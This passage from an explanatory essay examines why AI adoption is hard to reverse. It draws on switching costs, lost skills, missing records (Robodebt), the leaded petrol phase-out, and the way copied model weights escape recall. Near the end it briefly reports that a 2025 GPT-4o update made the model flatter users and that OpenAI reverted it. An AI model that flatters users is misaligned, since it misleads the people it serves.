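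Suppose abandoning a claims model would cost an insurer $1 million in the first month, and $100,000 more with each month that passes. If the insurer learns after five months that a fault in the model will cost it $2 million, it is worth spending $1.5 million to abandon the model. If it learns this after 20 months, abandoning the model would cost $3 million, and the insurer will probably keep it. Sienicki and Sienicki make the related point that an organisation can have the legal right to switch off a system but no workable way to operate without it.

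The Swedish payments company Klarna partly reversed a change of this kind. In 2024 it said that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. The next year its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that focusing too much on cost had lowered quality, and Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again while keeping the assistant. It could rehire because many people outside the company still knew how to do the job.

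### Lost skills and missing records

The US Naval Academy dropped its course on navigating by the stars in 1998, when satellite navigation seemed to have made it unnecessary. It brought the subject back in 2015 because of concern that an enemy could interfere with the satellites. The skill was still available after 17 years. The US Merchant Marine Academy had kept teaching it because its students needed it to pass their licensing exam.

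An old rule in another institution had kept a change reversible, perhaps without anyone intending it. Hospitals could do the same on purpose by requiring doctors to pass some exams without AI. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial suggests that a short period of AI use doesn't make the change irreversible, though the loss of skill might last longer once the people who could teach the older method have retired.

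Institutions also need records of how things were before a change to undo it. A hospital that never measured its doctors' performance before introducing AI won't know what level to restore. If an insurer deletes old claims files, nobody can work out which customers it owes $200, even if it has the money to repay them.

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much records matter and what a reversal can cost. From 2015 the government used an automated system to look for welfare recipients who had been overpaid. The system took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year, and compared the result with what the person had reported every two weeks. Many recipients had irregular work, so the comparison produced debts they didn't owe. The system used a simple averaging rule, not machine learning, but it repeated a single error across hundreds of thousands of separate decisions.

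The government stopped relying on income averaging alone in November 2019. According to the Federal Court, it had unlawfully collected A$751 million from about 381,000 people, and it was able to refund them using its records. It also paid A$112 million in compensation under a 2021 settlement and agreed to pay another A$475 million in 2025. The refunds and compensation come to about A$1.78 for every dollar wrongly collected, excluding legal and administrative costs. Bereaved families told a royal commission that the debts had contributed to their relatives' suicides, which no payment could reverse.

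### How leaded petrol ended

Oil companies began adding a lead compound to petrol in the 1920s to make engines run more smoothly. Cars then released small amounts of lead wherever people drove. The lead built up in people's bodies and impaired children's mental development, though no single tank of petrol poisoned a particular child. By the 1970s, cars, refineries and filling stations around the world had adapted to leaded fuel.

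Governments phased out leaded petrol for cars by restricting how much lead refineries could add, which was far easier than inspecting every driver. They did this without recalling any cars or identifying individual victims. Catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases, also helped because lead ruins them, so new cars that had them needed unleaded fuel. Algeria was the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars, in July 2021, almost a century after the first sales. Many small aircraft still use leaded fuel.

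Acting at the source was slow but brought large benefits. The average level of lead in Americans' blood fell by 78% between the late 1970s and about 1990, partly because manufacturers also stopped using lead to seal food cans. But lead from old exhaust fumes remains in soil, and people who absorbed it can carry it in their bones for decades. In a trial of 780 children with raised lead levels, published in 2001, a drug removed some of the lead from their blood but didn't improve their scores on tests of mental ability.

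The phase-out of leaded petrol is encouraging for anyone who wants to stop accumulative harm from AI, since the fuel had millions of users and no central operator. But drivers use up petrol and have to buy more, so a rule for refineries reaches them within weeks. Someone who has downloaded an AI model can run it for years without contacting the developer again.

Acting at the source would still help if people gradually replaced their models. In the insurance example, customers go on losing $500,000 a day through derivative models after the developer fixes its own. If firms replaced half of the remaining faulty derivatives each year, about 3% would still be in use after five years. Customers would lose about another $260 million in total. Without replacement, they would lose that much every year and a half. A regulator could speed up replacement by helping firms switch, without having to find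 every copy.

### Which obstacles come from copying and branching

Many of these obstacles are older than AI. The table compares how they arise in other technologies and in AI models.

| Feature | Where else it occurs | What is different about AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Copies beyond recall | Leaked documents and pirated films | A copied model can go on making decisions |
| Descendants that keep a trait | Crop varieties and software built on shared code | Developers can make a new branch quickly and leave its parent unrecorded |
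| Nobody can stop every copy | Products with many suppliers, such as petrol | A user with the weights no longer needs a supplier |
| Adapted users and institutions | Any widely used technology | One general model can enter many kinds of work at once |
| Lost skills and records | Any technology that replaces a human practice | Several related skills can decline at the same time |

Copying an AI system makes it hard to recall, and modifying the copies produces descendants that a recall would also have to reach. Together these make it harder to stop every copy, although a product with many independent makers can cause the same difficulty. Even without copying or modification, users would adapt to the system and skills would be lost if every institution rented the same private model from one company.

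Precautions are therefore useful at different times. A developer has to test a model before releasing its weights, because other people may copy the model, along with any missed defect, within hours. An institution can reduce its dependence on AI long after adopting it, provided somebody still has the necessary skills. If GPT-4o had been open-weight, users attached to it could have kept running it after February 2026, and OpenAI's decision to retire it would have had much less effect.

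Copying can also make reversal easier. When a 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter users, OpenAI could undo it within days because it had kept the earlier version. A hospital with its own copy of last year's model could likewise return to it if this year's proved worse. A hospital that rents a private model can go back only if the developer still offers the old version.
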